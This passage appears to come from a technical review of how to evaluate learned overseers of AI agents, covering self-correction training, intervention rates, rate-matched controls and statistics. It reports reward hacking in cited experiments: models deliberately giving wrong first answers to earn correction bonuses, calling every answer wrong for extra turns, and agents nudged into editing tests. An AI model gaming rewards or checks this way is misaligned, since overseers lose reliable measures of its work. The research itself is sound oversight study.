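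Mendi and Bent suggest using an average over many decisions, or a learned prediction, as the baseline for each reward instead of the group's own average. If every member of a group made the same wrong choice, their rewards would then fall below the baseline, and training would make that choice less likely. For an overseer rewarded by task success, this change would discourage not intervening whenever the agent failed more often than the baseline implies, even on tasks where no intervention could prevent failure. The overseer would then at least try intervening, and training could correct it based on the results.

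### Forced and random interventions

Engineers can avoid the trap by making the overseer intervene sometimes even when it estimates that it should not. Shen and colleagues did this in training by requiring notes at every selected point. In deployment, an overseer could intervene in a small random share of runs, which would allow a fair comparison with the others. If the overseer chose the runs itself, it would tend to interrupt those already going badly, and its interventions would look worse than they are.

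Suppose engineers force a rollback in a random 1% of 100,000 calendar tasks. If these 1,000 rollbacks lower the success rate by 8 percentage points, as the reference overseer's did, about 80 tasks will fail that would otherwise have succeeded. The engineers will learn the average effect of a rollback to within about 3 percentage points, but they mainly need to know its effect when the risk of failure is high. Only 50 of the rollbacks fall in the riskiest 5% of tasks, so the margin of error there is about 14 points. They would learn more from the same number of rollbacks if they made most of them in risky tasks, as long as they still chose at random which of those tasks to interrupt.

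Random trials are hardest to justify where an overseer matters most. An unnecessary emergency stop can injure someone, and disconnecting a sound power line can overload other lines. Letting through a payment that the overseer would have blocked, to test whether the block was needed, may cause an irreversible loss. The trials are also slow when dangerous states are rare. If a dangerous state occurs once in 10,000 decision points and the overseer intervenes at random at 1% of all decision points, it will try the intervention in that state about once per million decision points.

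Engineers should do most of their experimenting with a learned overseer's interventions in a simulator or a copy of the environment, where a bad intervention does little harm, although the results may not carry over to the real system. They can limit live trials to reversible interventions, such as warnings, and to states where both intervening and waiting are acceptable. A fixed rule can keep a dangerous action blocked whatever the overseer has learned. This prevents the overseer from dropping the block after a run of false alarms, but also from discovering that the block is unnecessary.

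If no available intervention helps, each one forced for exploration wastes effort or does harm, and its only benefit is evidence that the overseer is right to hold back. If the agent never changes, a thorough trial before deployment may provide enough of that evidence. But if engineers replace the agent every few months, r and d change, as b does in a drifting process, so the engineers need to repeat the trial with each new agent.

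## Experiments in which overseers gained by acting less

In self-correction experiments, one language model answers a question, reads its answer and then answers again, so it is both agent and overseer. It intervenes when it changes its answer, and the null policy is to keep the first answer. Unlike tests of hand-set rollback rules, these experiments can show whether training leads an overseer to the null policy.

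Kumar and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2024, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and 500 competition maths problems. After the model gave its first answer, they told it that there might be an error and asked it to correct any error, without revealing whether the answer was right.

The untrained model did badly as its own overseer. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time and its second answers only 41.4%. In the two-by-two table, r was about 10% and d was 30%, which gives a break-even failure rate of 76%. Only 47% of the model's first answers were wrong, so it would have done better to keep them all.

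### Second answers that repeat the first

Kumar and colleagues first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They built one set of examples from the model's own successful corrections and another by pairing a wrong answer with a right answer to the same problem. They extended each set with cases in which both answers were right, to teach the model to leave right answers alone. The table also includes the two-stage reinforcement learning that they eventually adopted. All figures are percentages of the 500 problems.

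| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections, plus right-to-right cases | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Paired answers | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Paired answers, plus right-to-right cases | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-stage reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

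The version trained on paired answers plus right-to-right cases is a clear example of degenerate suppression. Its second-answer accuracy was 13.6 percentage points higher than the untrained model's, but it corrected no errors. Of that gain, 11.2 points came from no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, and 2.4 came from better first answers. Its failure to correct errors was not justified, because two-stage training later taught the same base model to make useful corrections.

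These counts leave out revisions that change the text but not the result, so Kumar and colleagues also measured edit distance. This is the number of small edits needed to turn one response into the other, and they divided this number by the combined length of the two. The untrained model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, but the versions trained on successful corrections or on paired answers often changed nothing.

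A model that makes few edits can still do considerable harm, because changing one number is enough to spoil a maths answer. The version trained only on successful corrections often left the text alone, yet it spoiled 19.6% of the problems, more than the untrained model did.

### Why rewards alone did not help

Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself, which let it practise on its own mistakes. They rewarded only the second answer, expecting it to improve more than the first. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them did not grow, and the model soon began to repeat its first answer most of the time.

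The model can earn the full reward on the training problems in two ways. It can learn to find and fix its errors, or it can learn to answer correctly the first time and then repeat that answer. Only learning to fix errors helps on new problems that the model gets wrong at first, but the reward does not favour it. Once the model rarely changes an answer, it also produces few successful corrections for training to reinforce, which is the trap described in the previous section.

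The remedy has two stages. In the first, training rewards right second answers while a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore cannot raise its reward by improving its first answers, and has to learn to improve on them. In the second stage, training rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

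With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is α when a wrong answer becomes right, −α when a right answer becomes wrong, and 0 when the result stays the same.

After this training, the model corrected its answers to 29 of the 500 problems and made 7 correct answers wrong, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. The break-even failure rate fell to about 14%, well below the 40% failure rate of the model's first answers. The second answers beat the first by 4.4 points, so this counts as selective intervention.

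Even here, most of the improvement over the untrained model came from other sources. Second-answer accuracy rose by 23.0 points, which divides into

23.0 = 11.2 (harm removed) + 7.4 (better first answers) + 4.4 (corrections)

Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction, which is the difference between the original loss of 11.2 points and the final gain of 4.4. By that measure, a model that never changed an answer would have improved by 11.2 points.

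The evidence is stronger for programming. Before training, Gemini 1.0 Pro's second attempts at HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, already succeeded 3.0 percentage points more often than its first. After two-stage training, the gap grew to 12.2 points. The share of tasks that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, and first attempts got slightly worse, so neither suppression nor better first answers can account for the gain.

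Kumar and colleagues also compared correcting answers with generating more of them. They allowed 32 answers per maths problem and took the most common answer as final. Generating all 32 independently raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 and correcting each one raised it by 10.5 points.

Both stages appear to matter. The gain from correction fell from 4.4 to 2.2 points without the first stage, and to 2.6 without the bonus. A version that learned only to give good first answers scored 61.8% on its first answers but lost 2.4 points when asked to correct itself, so a model can become a better agent and still be a harmful overseer.

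### What later studies found

Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, reproduced the collapse in a different model family. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer maths problems twice, and the share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply. But the few changes it still made raised accuracy from 62.1% on the first answer to 64.0% on the second, averaged over 32 runs per problem. By the definitions used here, that is selective intervention, even though Jiang and colleagues describe the model as having collapsed. A falling rate of change is therefore a reason to check whether the remaining changes are useful.

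The researchers' own method has the model decide explicitly whether to intervene. After its first answer, the model writes whether it thinks that answer is right, and it answers again only if it thinks the first was wrong. When the researchers made it revise every time, the second answers again became copies of the first. With the choice restored, accuracy rose from 62.2% to 65.2%.

The trained model judged its answers much better than this gain suggests. It recognised 65.8% of its wrong answers and mistakenly rejected 8.8% of its right ones. At those rates it would choose to revise about 30% of its answers, and about four in five of those would be wrong. Revision could therefore have added almost 25 points, but it added 3. Failures were also easier to predict than to prevent in the experiment with the rollback monitor's critic.

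The method gave the best final accuracy for all three models that Jiang and colleagues tested, but not always the largest gain from correction. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of maths problems, correction added 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the researchers' own version of Kumar and colleagues' two-stage training. The new method still had higher final accuracy there because its first answers were better.

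The opposite failure occurred in a variant of the same experiments, where the reward for a revised answer also counted towards the judgement that had led to the revision. The model learned to call every answer wrong, because that verdict gave it another turn to earn reward. Jiang and colleagues prevented this by rewarding each judgement only for its own accuracy.

A bonus for corrections can also reward deliberate mistakes. Under Kumar and colleagues' formula, two right answers earn a total of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α. If α is greater than 1, as they recommend, the model could earn more by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Their model shows no sign of this, since its first answers improved.

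Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, trained models that answer questions about images. They gave a reward of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.75 for being right both times. After about 200 training steps, the model would reason its way to the right answer, write down a wrong one and then correct it. The number of corrections can therefore rise without any benefit to the user when one model controls both the first answer and the revision.

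Ding and colleagues found the familiar collapse when they rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy was nearly identical before and after correction. Successful corrections were too rare to learn from, making up less than 1% of responses even when training encouraged the model to reflect. The researchers therefore made more examples by joining the first half of one response to the second half of another, so 8 responses to a question gave 64 combinations. They trained only the second half at first. Later they trained the first half too, but only on examples where both halves were right or both were wrong.

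The resulting model averaged 71.7 on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.7 for the best standard method and 67.4 for the same training without the recombined examples. That difference reflects both better corrections and better first answers. On one benchmark where the researchers scored the two separately, the corrected answers were more accurate.

*MM-ReCoder* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that write code to reproduce a chart. The method first generates many different revisions of the same first attempt, and only then trains the first attempt and the revision together.

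Newer reasoning models write out long working before they give a final answer, and often keep checking an answer they have already reached. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses to maths problems from each of eight such models. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Overall, the checking raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points and took up 17% to 48% of the text the models generated.

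These models do beat the null policy, but they do a lot of checking to get there. In many of the checks that changed nothing, the answer was already right. Kang and colleagues found that training on examples with more checking raised accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from the checking itself.

*Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes models that could not reason well enough in Korean and did not learn to correct their maths in that language through reinforcement learning. Such a model may have no useful correction to offer, so keeping its first answer may be justified. But the test used only problems that the model had already got wrong, so it could not measure how many right answers a revision would change to wrong ones.

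### Handing control back to the agent

In self-correction, training changes the agent along with the overseer. SURE-Act, the controller that overrides a tool-using agent's choice of next step, avoids this complication because the agent stays fixed. Its interventions became rarer because of the hand-back rule, not because the controller learned to act less. Liu and colleagues set the rule's threshold of three identical proposals before running the tests.

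The way the researchers trained the controller may explain why it did harm when it stayed on. They saved the environment at 1,036 decision points, tried each permitted kind of step from each point, and then let the agent finish the task alone. The resulting 3,115 outcomes measure the effect of one override followed by no others. A controller that overrides the agent at nearly every decision point creates situations that its training data never covered.

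Liu and colleagues also varied the number of identical proposals needed for a hand-back. The table shows the change in score relative to the agent alone, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Proposals before hand-back | Override rate, development tasks | Change in score | Override rate, new tasks | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | +0.038 (0.015 to 0.061) | 10% | +0.036 (0.018 to 0.053) |
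| 3 | 19% | +0.036 (0.016 to 0.055) | 20% | +0.023 (0.002 to 0.043) |
| 4 | 31% | +0.035 (0.017 to 0.054) | 32% | +0.004 (−0.014 to 0.023) |
| 5 | 44% | +0.012 (−0.011 to 0.034) | 42% | −0.007 (−0.025 to 0.010) |

On both sets of tasks, the score was highest at the lowest override rate tested. At a rate of zero, the controller would not change the score at all, so the best rate in this experiment is above zero. With the rollback critic, by contrast, the score stayed below the agent's own at every threshold. On these results, an optimiser that adjusted only the hand-back rule would make the controller act less but would not switch it off.

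That argument depends on the gains being real. The intervals in the table make the gains look more certain than they are, because they reflect only how the result varies between selections of tasks from the same families. When Liu and colleagues resampled whole families in their main test on new tasks, the gain was 0.022, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.066.

A few overrides of any sensible kind might help, so even a real gain over the agent alone would not show that the controller chooses well. Liu and colleagues therefore compared it with a fixed schedule that overrode at nearly the same rate (23.1% of decision points against 22.6%) but always imposed the same kind of step. This is a form of rate-matched control (see "Comparisons that separate better judgement from less interference").

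In that comparison, the controller gained 0.028 over the agent alone and the schedule gained 0.008. Only the controller's interval excluded zero, but comparing the two directly did not show that the controller was better. The paired difference was 0.020, with an interval from −0.004 to 0.044, and a replication gave 0.014, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.042. Both estimates favour the controller, but both intervals include zero, so the controller may choose no better than the schedule.

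In another test on the new tasks, the controller was no better than chance at identifying the best kind of step. It chose the worst kind 8.7% of the time, compared with 30.9% for random choice, but always choosing a lookup would have lowered that to 4.8%. If SURE-Act does help on new tasks, this may be because it makes a few harmless interventions early on and then stops.

The negative correlation between override rate and score doesn't establish that overriding less raises the score either, because rules that intervene more often may also intervene in worse ways. In a separate comparison, two rules that overrode every decision point scored about 0.15 below SURE-Act, but most of their overrides were questions to the user. Their low scores could be due to the kind of intervention as much as the number.

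An agent with 4 billion parameters gained more (0.058) than one with 8 billion (0.022). Liu and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because a weaker agent has less competence for the hand-back rule to preserve. The break-even formula makes the result less surprising, since a weaker agent fails more often. Both intervals include zero, so the difference may not be real.

SURE-Act with the hand-back rule beats the agent alone on average scores, so by that measure it is not a case of degenerate suppression. However, it has not been shown to intervene selectively, because a fixed schedule might do as well. Critical errors rose on the new tasks, as they had on the development tasks, but by smaller amounts (0.004 and 0.012).

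### A governor that causes failures

An overseer can get trapped by the consequences of its own interventions. Ziegler (2026) built a simulation to study this in *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance*. An agent has 16 steps to find and summarise a file, but its instructions contain a mistake, such as a wrong filename, so it has to look around. The overseer, called the governor, watches for failed actions. It steers the agent towards inspecting the workspace and blocks it from repeating actions that have failed.

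Ziegler made the governor's interventions costly on purpose. The governor has an intensity, g, which is 0 when all is well, 0.75 after a failed action and higher still if the agent seems stuck. Whenever g rises, the agent's next tool call may fail artificially, with probability

α × (increase in g)², up to a maximum of 1

where α sets the size of the cost. At α = 1, the jump from 0 to 0.75 causes a failure 56% of the time. At α = 2, the formula gives 1.125, so failure is certain.

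Suppose the agent tries to open a file that doesn't exist. The attempt fails and the governor's intensity jumps to 0.75. The agent then sensibly lists the folder's contents, but this call fails because of the jump. The governor records the listing as a failed action and blocks further attempts, although they would now work. If the agent keeps proposing it, the governor keeps blocking it until the steps run out. Ziegler calls this a block storm. One artificial failure is enough to start it, even if the governor's intensity rises no further.

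The proposed remedy is a backoff rule, which makes the governor act less often after it has caused failures. The governor keeps a running estimate, s, of how often it causes them. After each tool call it multiplies s by 0.7, and it adds 0.3 if it caused that call to fail. At each step it then intervenes with probability

1 − k × s, or 0 if that is negative

where k sets how strongly it backs off. With k = 3, one artificial failure raises s from 0 to 0.3 and cuts the chance of intervening to 10%. After one ordinary tool call the chance is back to 37%, and after two it is 56%. The agent therefore gets a few steps in which it can repeat the blocked action.

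In the experiment, the governor receives information about which failures it caused. A real overseer would have to infer this, and might not be able to distinguish the failures it caused from ordinary faults. The governor could also have used that information to remove those failures from its list of actions to block. Ziegler did not test this, but suggests comparing the backoff rule with simpler remedies, such as allowing a limited number of retries or letting old failures expire.

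The main tests used two hand-coded agents. The persistent agent keeps choosing actions that have failed, while the impulsive one chooses more randomly. Each success rate comes from 16,000 simulated runs over eight tasks.

| Condition | Persistent agent | Impulsive agent |
|---|---|---|
| No governor | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Always-on governor, no cost | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| Always-on governor, α = 2 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
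| Backoff governor, α = 2 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Governor at a fixed, matched rate, α = 2 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

For the persistent agent, the cost turned a very useful governor into a harmful one. The backoff rule raised success from 0.19 with the always-on governor to 0.40. Of that gain, 0.12 came from undoing the governor's harm and 0.09 was improvement over the agent's success without a governor. The fixed-rate governor intervened at random on 45% of steps, compared with 46% for the backoff rule. It beat the always-on governor by 0.11 but did slightly worse than no governor.

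The fixed-rate governor is therefore a case of degenerate suppression and the backoff governor one of selective intervention, even though both improved on the same reference by acting less, and to the same extent. A gain from acting less is not degenerate in itself. The two governors differ in when they held back, and the backoff governor could time this well only because the experiment identified for it which failures were its own.

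The backoff rule did not help the impulsive agent, because the always-on governor was not harming it. The score was 0.11 with the always-on governor and 0.09 with no governor.

To test whether the result was an artefact of the invented error messages, Ziegler had the simulation corrupt the file path so that the real tool returned a genuine error. The persistent agent's success under the always-on governor fell to 0.19, almost the same as the 0.18 with invented messages. This shows that the result doesn't depend on how the failure comes about, but not that ordinary interventions cause such failures.

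### The missing runs without a governor

Ziegler repeated the test with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in place of the hand-coded agent. Each condition had 48 runs, eight on each of six tasks. At α = 2, the agent succeeded in 16 runs with the always-on governor and in 36 with backoff at k = 3. The average number of blocks per run fell from 7.6 to 0.3.

Nearly all of the improvement came from three tasks, on which the agent went from 1 success in 24 runs to 23. On another task, its successes fell from 8 out of 8 to 5. On a sixth task, it answered in every run, up from one in eight, but none of its answers matched the expected text. Ziegler had also chosen or designed the tasks after a pilot so that the governor would have something to do.

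None of the runs left Gemini without a governor, so the gain of 0.42 cannot be divided as the persistent agent's was. If x is the success rate that Gemini would have reached alone, then

0.42 = (x − 0.33) + (0.75 − x)

where the first bracket is harm removed and the second is help. If x were 0.50, the backoff governor would be adding 0.25 to what the agent could do alone. If x were 0.83, it would be making the agent worse.

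The higher figure is plausible. With no artificial failures, the governed agent succeeded in 83% of runs and the governor blocked it only about once in every ten, so the agent may have needed little help. Without a governor there would be no artificial failures either, because only a rise in the governor's intensity causes them. But the governor also steered Gemini through messages in its prompt, and the results with hand-coded agents show that a governor that causes no artificial failures can make a very large difference.

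The Gemini runs had no rate-matched governor either. Even if backoff did beat the agent alone, it would be unclear whether its timing mattered or whether any governor that intervened as rarely would have done as well. Another 48 runs without a governor would be enough to distinguish an x of 0.50 from the 0.75 reached with backoff, but not 0.75 from 0.83.

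## Comparisons that separate better judgement from less interference

Ziegler's Gemini experiment had no runs without a governor and no comparison governor matched on intervention rate, so it could not show whether a score rose because the governor did less harm or because it timed its interventions well. Scores can also rise for other reasons, which an evaluator can rule out one at a time by adding simpler overseers to the comparison.

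### From the null policy to the ideal overseer

The null policy comes first. A learned overseer that beats it must be doing more than removing the harm its predecessor did.

The evaluator should then raise the reference overseer's threshold until it intervenes as often as the learned overseer, changing nothing else. If it does as well as the learned overseer, training has achieved no more than engineers could have by adjusting one setting. In the calendar example, overseer B completed 740 tasks, the agent alone 700 and the reference overseer 620. Suppose the reference overseer would complete 710 if it rolled back as rarely as B. Then, of B's gain of 120 tasks over the reference overseer, 80 come from removing the harm the reference overseer did, 10 from the higher threshold and only 30 from anything else B learned in training.

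A rate-matched control, which intervenes as often as the learned overseer but at random times, tests whether a few interventions would help regardless of timing. It should use the learned overseer's own corrections, so that only the timing differs. If the control matches only the average rate over all tasks, the comparison measures how well the overseer chooses both which tasks to interrupt and when. If it makes the same number of interventions in each task, the comparison measures only the choice of when to intervene.

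Random timing can be too weak a control, because an overseer can beat it by learning a very simple rule. On HotPotQA, Vasudev and colleagues' critic scored higher than a random control with the same intervention rate, but a rule that only forbade early interventions did nearly as well as the critic. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), which reports the same experiment, concludes that avoiding early interventions accounts for most of the critic's practical benefit. Researchers can test for this by comparing the overseer with a fixed schedule, which intervenes at the same steps in every task or always imposes the same action, like the schedule that did about as well as SURE-Act.

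An interruption can also change the result regardless of its content, for instance by giving the agent an extra turn to think. A sham intervention controls for this by interrupting when the learned overseer would, but only with a pause or a neutral message. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control in an experiment where the intervention was an attack rather than a correction. After each failed attempt, a coding agent received either a note encouraging it to break the rules by editing the tests or a neutral note. With one attempt left, the hostile note raised the rate of detected violations by 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 15.9) compared with the neutral note. The agent got a note either way, so the difference must come from the note's content.

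A scripted correction replaces the overseer's learned correction with a fixed repair, such as undoing the last step and reloading the page. If the fixed repair does as well when applied at the same moments, the overseer did not need to learn which correction to make.

An ideal overseer, which has information that no real one would have, shows the best performance possible. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), language models watched a student work on 30 brain teasers. On the six that the student would have solved alone, the models' intervention rate was 0.72, but it fell to zero when they had full information. The models were therefore able to hold back, but without that information they could not tell when to do so. Human overseers intervened on these six at about the same rate with full information (0.40) as without it (0.37).

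Luck can make such a ceiling too high. If two actions each have a 50% chance of success, someone who runs both and picks the better result will succeed 75% of the time, even though neither action is better than the other. Liu and colleagues calculated that always choosing the best action would beat the best fixed action by 0.111 on their offline measure, and that SURE-Act's choices achieved 8.3% of that gain. But they estimated each action's value from a single run. When they repeated the runs, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, so part of the 0.111 is probably luck.

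The table shows what an evaluator can conclude about a learned overseer from these comparisons. More than one row can apply.

| Result for the learned overseer | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Beats the reference overseer but not the null policy | The gain came from removing harm |
| Beats the null policy but not the reference overseer at the same rate | Raising the old threshold would have done as well |
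| Beats the null policy but not random timing at the same rate | A few interventions help, but their timing does not matter |
| Beats random timing but not the null policy | It has some judgement, but its interventions still do at least as much harm as good |
| Beats random timing but not a fixed schedule | The useful part of its timing is a simple rule |
| Beats the null policy but not a sham | The interruption helps, and the correction adds nothing |
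| Beats a sham but not a scripted correction | The correction helps, but engineers could have written it by hand |
| Matches the null policy, as does the ideal overseer | Restraint is justified with these interventions |
| Matches the null policy, while the ideal overseer does much better | Useful interventions probably exist, but the overseer cannot identify them |

"Beats" means the interval for the difference lies above zero. "Not" and "matches" need an interval narrow enough to exclude any difference worth having, because a small experiment can miss a real difference.

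### Is it fair to match the rate?

An overseer's main skill may be choosing how often to intervene. A rate-matched control intervenes equally often, so comparing the overseer with it could hide what the overseer has learned. The choice of rate can matter. For example, SURE-Act's score on new tasks fell as its override rate rose.

But the comparison with the null policy already gives credit for the rate, and the evaluator can divide that credit:

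V(learned) − V(null) = [V(random timing) − V(null)] + [V(learned) − V(random timing)]

where the random control intervenes at the learned overseer's rate. The first bracket is the value of intervening that often without judgement, and the rest is the value of good timing. For the Qwen agent on HotPotQA, the first bracket was negative at both rates that Vasudev and colleagues tried. If interventions at random do harm at every rate, the best rate for an overseer without judgement is zero, and its skill in choosing a rate can only turn it into the null policy. If random interventions help, the best rate is a single number that engineers can find by testing a few settings.

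The objection is stronger for an overseer that varies its rate, intervening often in difficult tasks and rarely in easy ones. The overseer gets credit for this skill when the control matches only its overall average, but not when the control matches its count in each task, because that control copies the skill. An evaluator should therefore report both comparisons.

### A learned corrector and a simple retreat

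In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made most of these comparisons on a simulated two-armed robot. The supervised agent was π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers did not retrain it. When it fails, the arm often slows, hovers or repeats a motion without finishing.

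Their overseer has a monitor and a corrector. The monitor raises an alarm if the arm's motion collapses after a time limit. The corrector then takes over for 40 steps and hands control back. The corrector is a small neural network that reads the robot's 14 joint angles and has no camera. It learned from rescues by a planner that could read the full state of the simulator. The researchers replayed 175 of these rescues, compared each with a run without the rescue, and kept the 87 that seemed necessary. They then added 29 from a fourth task.

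The comparison covered four tasks. Each task had 324 starting scenes, run three times with the overseer and three times without it, which gave 972 pairs per task. When the task was to hit a block with a hammer, the overseer raised the success rate by 13.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 54.0%. On the other three tasks, which involved rotating or placing objects, the changes were +0.6, +2.3 and −0.8 points, and each could be due to chance.

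The researchers then replaced parts of the overseer on the hammer task, keeping the same time limit of 148 steps.

| Condition | Pairs | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the arm | 324 | less than 2 either way |
| Make the same movement whatever the scene | 324 | less than 2 either way |
| Planner with the full simulator state | 324 | about −15 |
| Monitor with learned corrector | 972 | +13.5 (9.4 to 17.7) |
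| Monitor with scripted retreat | 972 | +14.9 |
| Timer with scripted retreat | 972 | +15.3 |

The pause is a sham intervention. On the same 324 pairs, success with the learned corrector was 15.7 points higher than with the pause (8.0 to 23.1) and 13.6 points higher than with the constant movement (5.6 to 21.3). Interrupting the arm or moving it arbitrarily was therefore not enough to match the learned corrector.

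The scripted retreat moves the joints back to where they were 120 steps earlier and then lets π0.5 try again. It involves no learning or planning, and it gained at least as much as the learned corrector.

The planner's failure shows that an overseer with better information can still do worse than the null policy, so such an overseer can't be assumed to set a ceiling on performance. Unlike the other overseers, the planner tried to finish the task itself instead of handing back control. Sheng and colleagues did not save the planner's individual pairs, so they treat the result only as evidence that it did harm.

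#### How many rescues were real

π0.5 chooses its movements partly at random, so a run that fails once may succeed the next time without help. To measure this, the researchers also ran the agent alone a second time from each scene, as a placebo. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Hammer task, 972 pairs | With the learned corrector | Agent alone, run again |
|---|---|---|
| Recoveries, of 447 runs that failed | 284 (63.5%) | 193 (43.2%) |
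| Disruptions, of 525 runs that succeeded | 153 (29.1%) | 193 (36.8%) |
| Net gain in successes | 131 | 0 |

About two thirds of the apparent recoveries would have happened anyway. The corrector recovered 91 more failed runs than the placebo, a difference of 20.4 percentage points (95% interval 14.1 to 26.2). It also caused 40 fewer disruptions, a difference of 7.6 points (2.5 to 12.9). A run that succeeded once can fail when repeated, and the corrector evidently prevented some of those failures. The net gain is still 131 runs (91 plus 40), but the comparison with the placebo changes the explanation for it.

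Retrying failed runs is another alternative to using an overseer. Since 46% of runs failed and 43.2% of those succeeded when repeated, a system that recognised each failure at the end, reset the scene and tried again would raise the success rate by about 19.9 percentage points. Sheng and colleagues did not test this because their overseer cannot put objects back, but they recommend the comparison wherever the scene can be reset.

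#### What the monitor and the correction contributed

In 400 runs without intervention, the monitor detected all 208 failures and raised a false alarm in 18% of the successes. Yet a timer that fired at step 148 did just as well on the hammer task. In a repeat of the experiment, the timer and the monitor, each with the scripted retreat, were equivalent within a 5-point margin that the researchers had set in advance.

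The timer does use some information. At least three quarters of the successful training runs had finished by step 148, so a run still going then is probably in trouble. The monitor's closer tracking of the arm added no detectable benefit here, but it may help elsewhere. On one of the placing tasks, a version of the learned corrector did 4.8 points worse (1.2 to 8.5) when the timer replaced the monitor.

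The learned correction also showed no advantage over the retreat. In the repeat, the estimates again slightly favoured the timer with the retreat, but they were too imprecise to show that the two were equivalent. The test conditions favoured the corrector, because the researchers had tuned its settings on development runs but had not tuned the script.

This is limited evidence against learning what to do. A corrector that reads only joint angles cannot react to a block in an unexpected place, and one with a camera might do better. Also, 27 of the 87 rescues came from planner routines that began with a retreat, so the network may simply have learned to retreat.

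The hammer result also differs from the rollback experiments in that intervening less would probably not have helped. The researchers trained a classifier to cancel alarms in runs that would recover by themselves. Cancelling an alarm in such a run avoids a possible disruption, while cancelling one in a failing run gives up a possible recovery. If x is the share of cancelled alarms that come from runs about to recover, cancelling pays when

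x · d > (1 − x) · r, or x > r / (r + d)

With r = 63.5% and d = 29.1%, x must exceed 68.6%, but the best classifier reached 63.3%. An optimiser that maximised success on this task would have gained little by suppressing the overseer's interventions.

### Zero-action references in physical control

In physical control, comparison with doing nothing is ordinary practice, as the power-grid competition's Do-Nothing Agent illustrates. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, tested controllers for simulated fluid flows, for example by rotating cylinders to reduce the forces on them. In three of their four test cases, they planned to pair each controlled run with an uncontrolled run from the same initial state. The gain is

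100 × (J₀ − J) / J₀

where J is the quantity to reduce under control, and J₀ is the same quantity when every action is zero. A controller that does nothing scores exactly zero.

In one study of a cluster of three cylinders, researchers froze every zero-action run before scoring any controller and checked each run with a hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file does. This prevents anyone from comparing a new controller with a different baseline, either by accident or to make the controller look better. Evaluators of language-model agents could do the same with the agent's results without an overseer, as long as the agent, tasks and grading stay the same.

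Comparison with no control showed that some controllers did harm. They could still have looked like progress if compared only with an even worse predecessor. Kong and Fresca fitted one control law to a learned flow model that had failed a check of how it responds to actions. That law raised the objective, where lower is better, by 18.04%, while a law fitted in the same way to a model that had passed the check reduced it by 16.04%. In another test, neural controllers trained through an accurate model made the objective 0.52% worse than no control, even when the researchers picked the best of eight training iterations for each controller.

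The good law's gain had a standard deviation of only 0.01 points across starting states, so eight pairs were enough to measure it. Language-model agents and robot policies vary far more.

### Telling a difference from noise

The evaluator should run every overseer on the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. In a comparison with the null policy, only the C recoveries and B disruptions affect the change in success, and statisticians call these the discordant pairs. If the overseer made no difference, each would be equally likely to be a recovery or a disruption. McNemar's test checks this with

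z = (C − B) / √(C + B)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. For the hammer task, it is 131 / √437, or 6.3.

This test treats every pair as independent, but Sheng and colleagues had three pairs from each scene. They therefore relied on a bootstrap, resampling the scenes with replacement 20,000 times while keeping each scene's three pairs together, and measured how much the result varied. This gave an interval of 9.4 to 17.7, nearly the same as the 9.4 to 17.6 found by treating the pairs as independent. Keeping the pairs together matters more when repeats of the same task closely resemble each other.

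Running the agent twice without an overseer measures how much its results vary by chance. On the hammer task, three runs from the same scene did not all give the same result in 60% of scenes. When the researchers also fixed the random numbers that the policy draws, three repeats of 100 scenes gave the same results every time, so the variation came from the policy, not the simulator. Liu and colleagues also ran their agent twice, and its average score changed by 0.007, compared with a gain of 0.034 for SURE-Act in the same test.

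Results can also drift between experiments. Sheng and colleagues repeated one set of 324 hammer pairs 11 times with identical code, and the agent's own success rate varied by up to 14.5 points. They did not find the cause. An evaluator who tests overseers on different days therefore needs to rerun the agent alone each time, so that each overseer's gain over that run can be compared as well as its success rate.

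#### Why two intervals are not enough

Even if a learned overseer's gain is clearly above zero and the control's is not, the overseer may not be better. For a single rotating cylinder, Kong and Fresca's control law reduced the objective by 3.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.14. A controller trained by standard reinforcement learning reduced it by 0.21%, with a standard deviation of 3.54. The law's gain is clearly real and the controller's could easily be zero, but the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from −6.10 to 13.35 points. The trained controller's results varied so much between training runs that it might be as good as the law.

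Two overseers are not necessarily equal just because the intervals around their scores overlap. If both do worse on the same tasks, their scores rise and fall together, and the difference can be much more certain than either score. The evaluator should subtract one overseer's result from the other's on each task and calculate an interval for those differences.

#### How many tasks it takes

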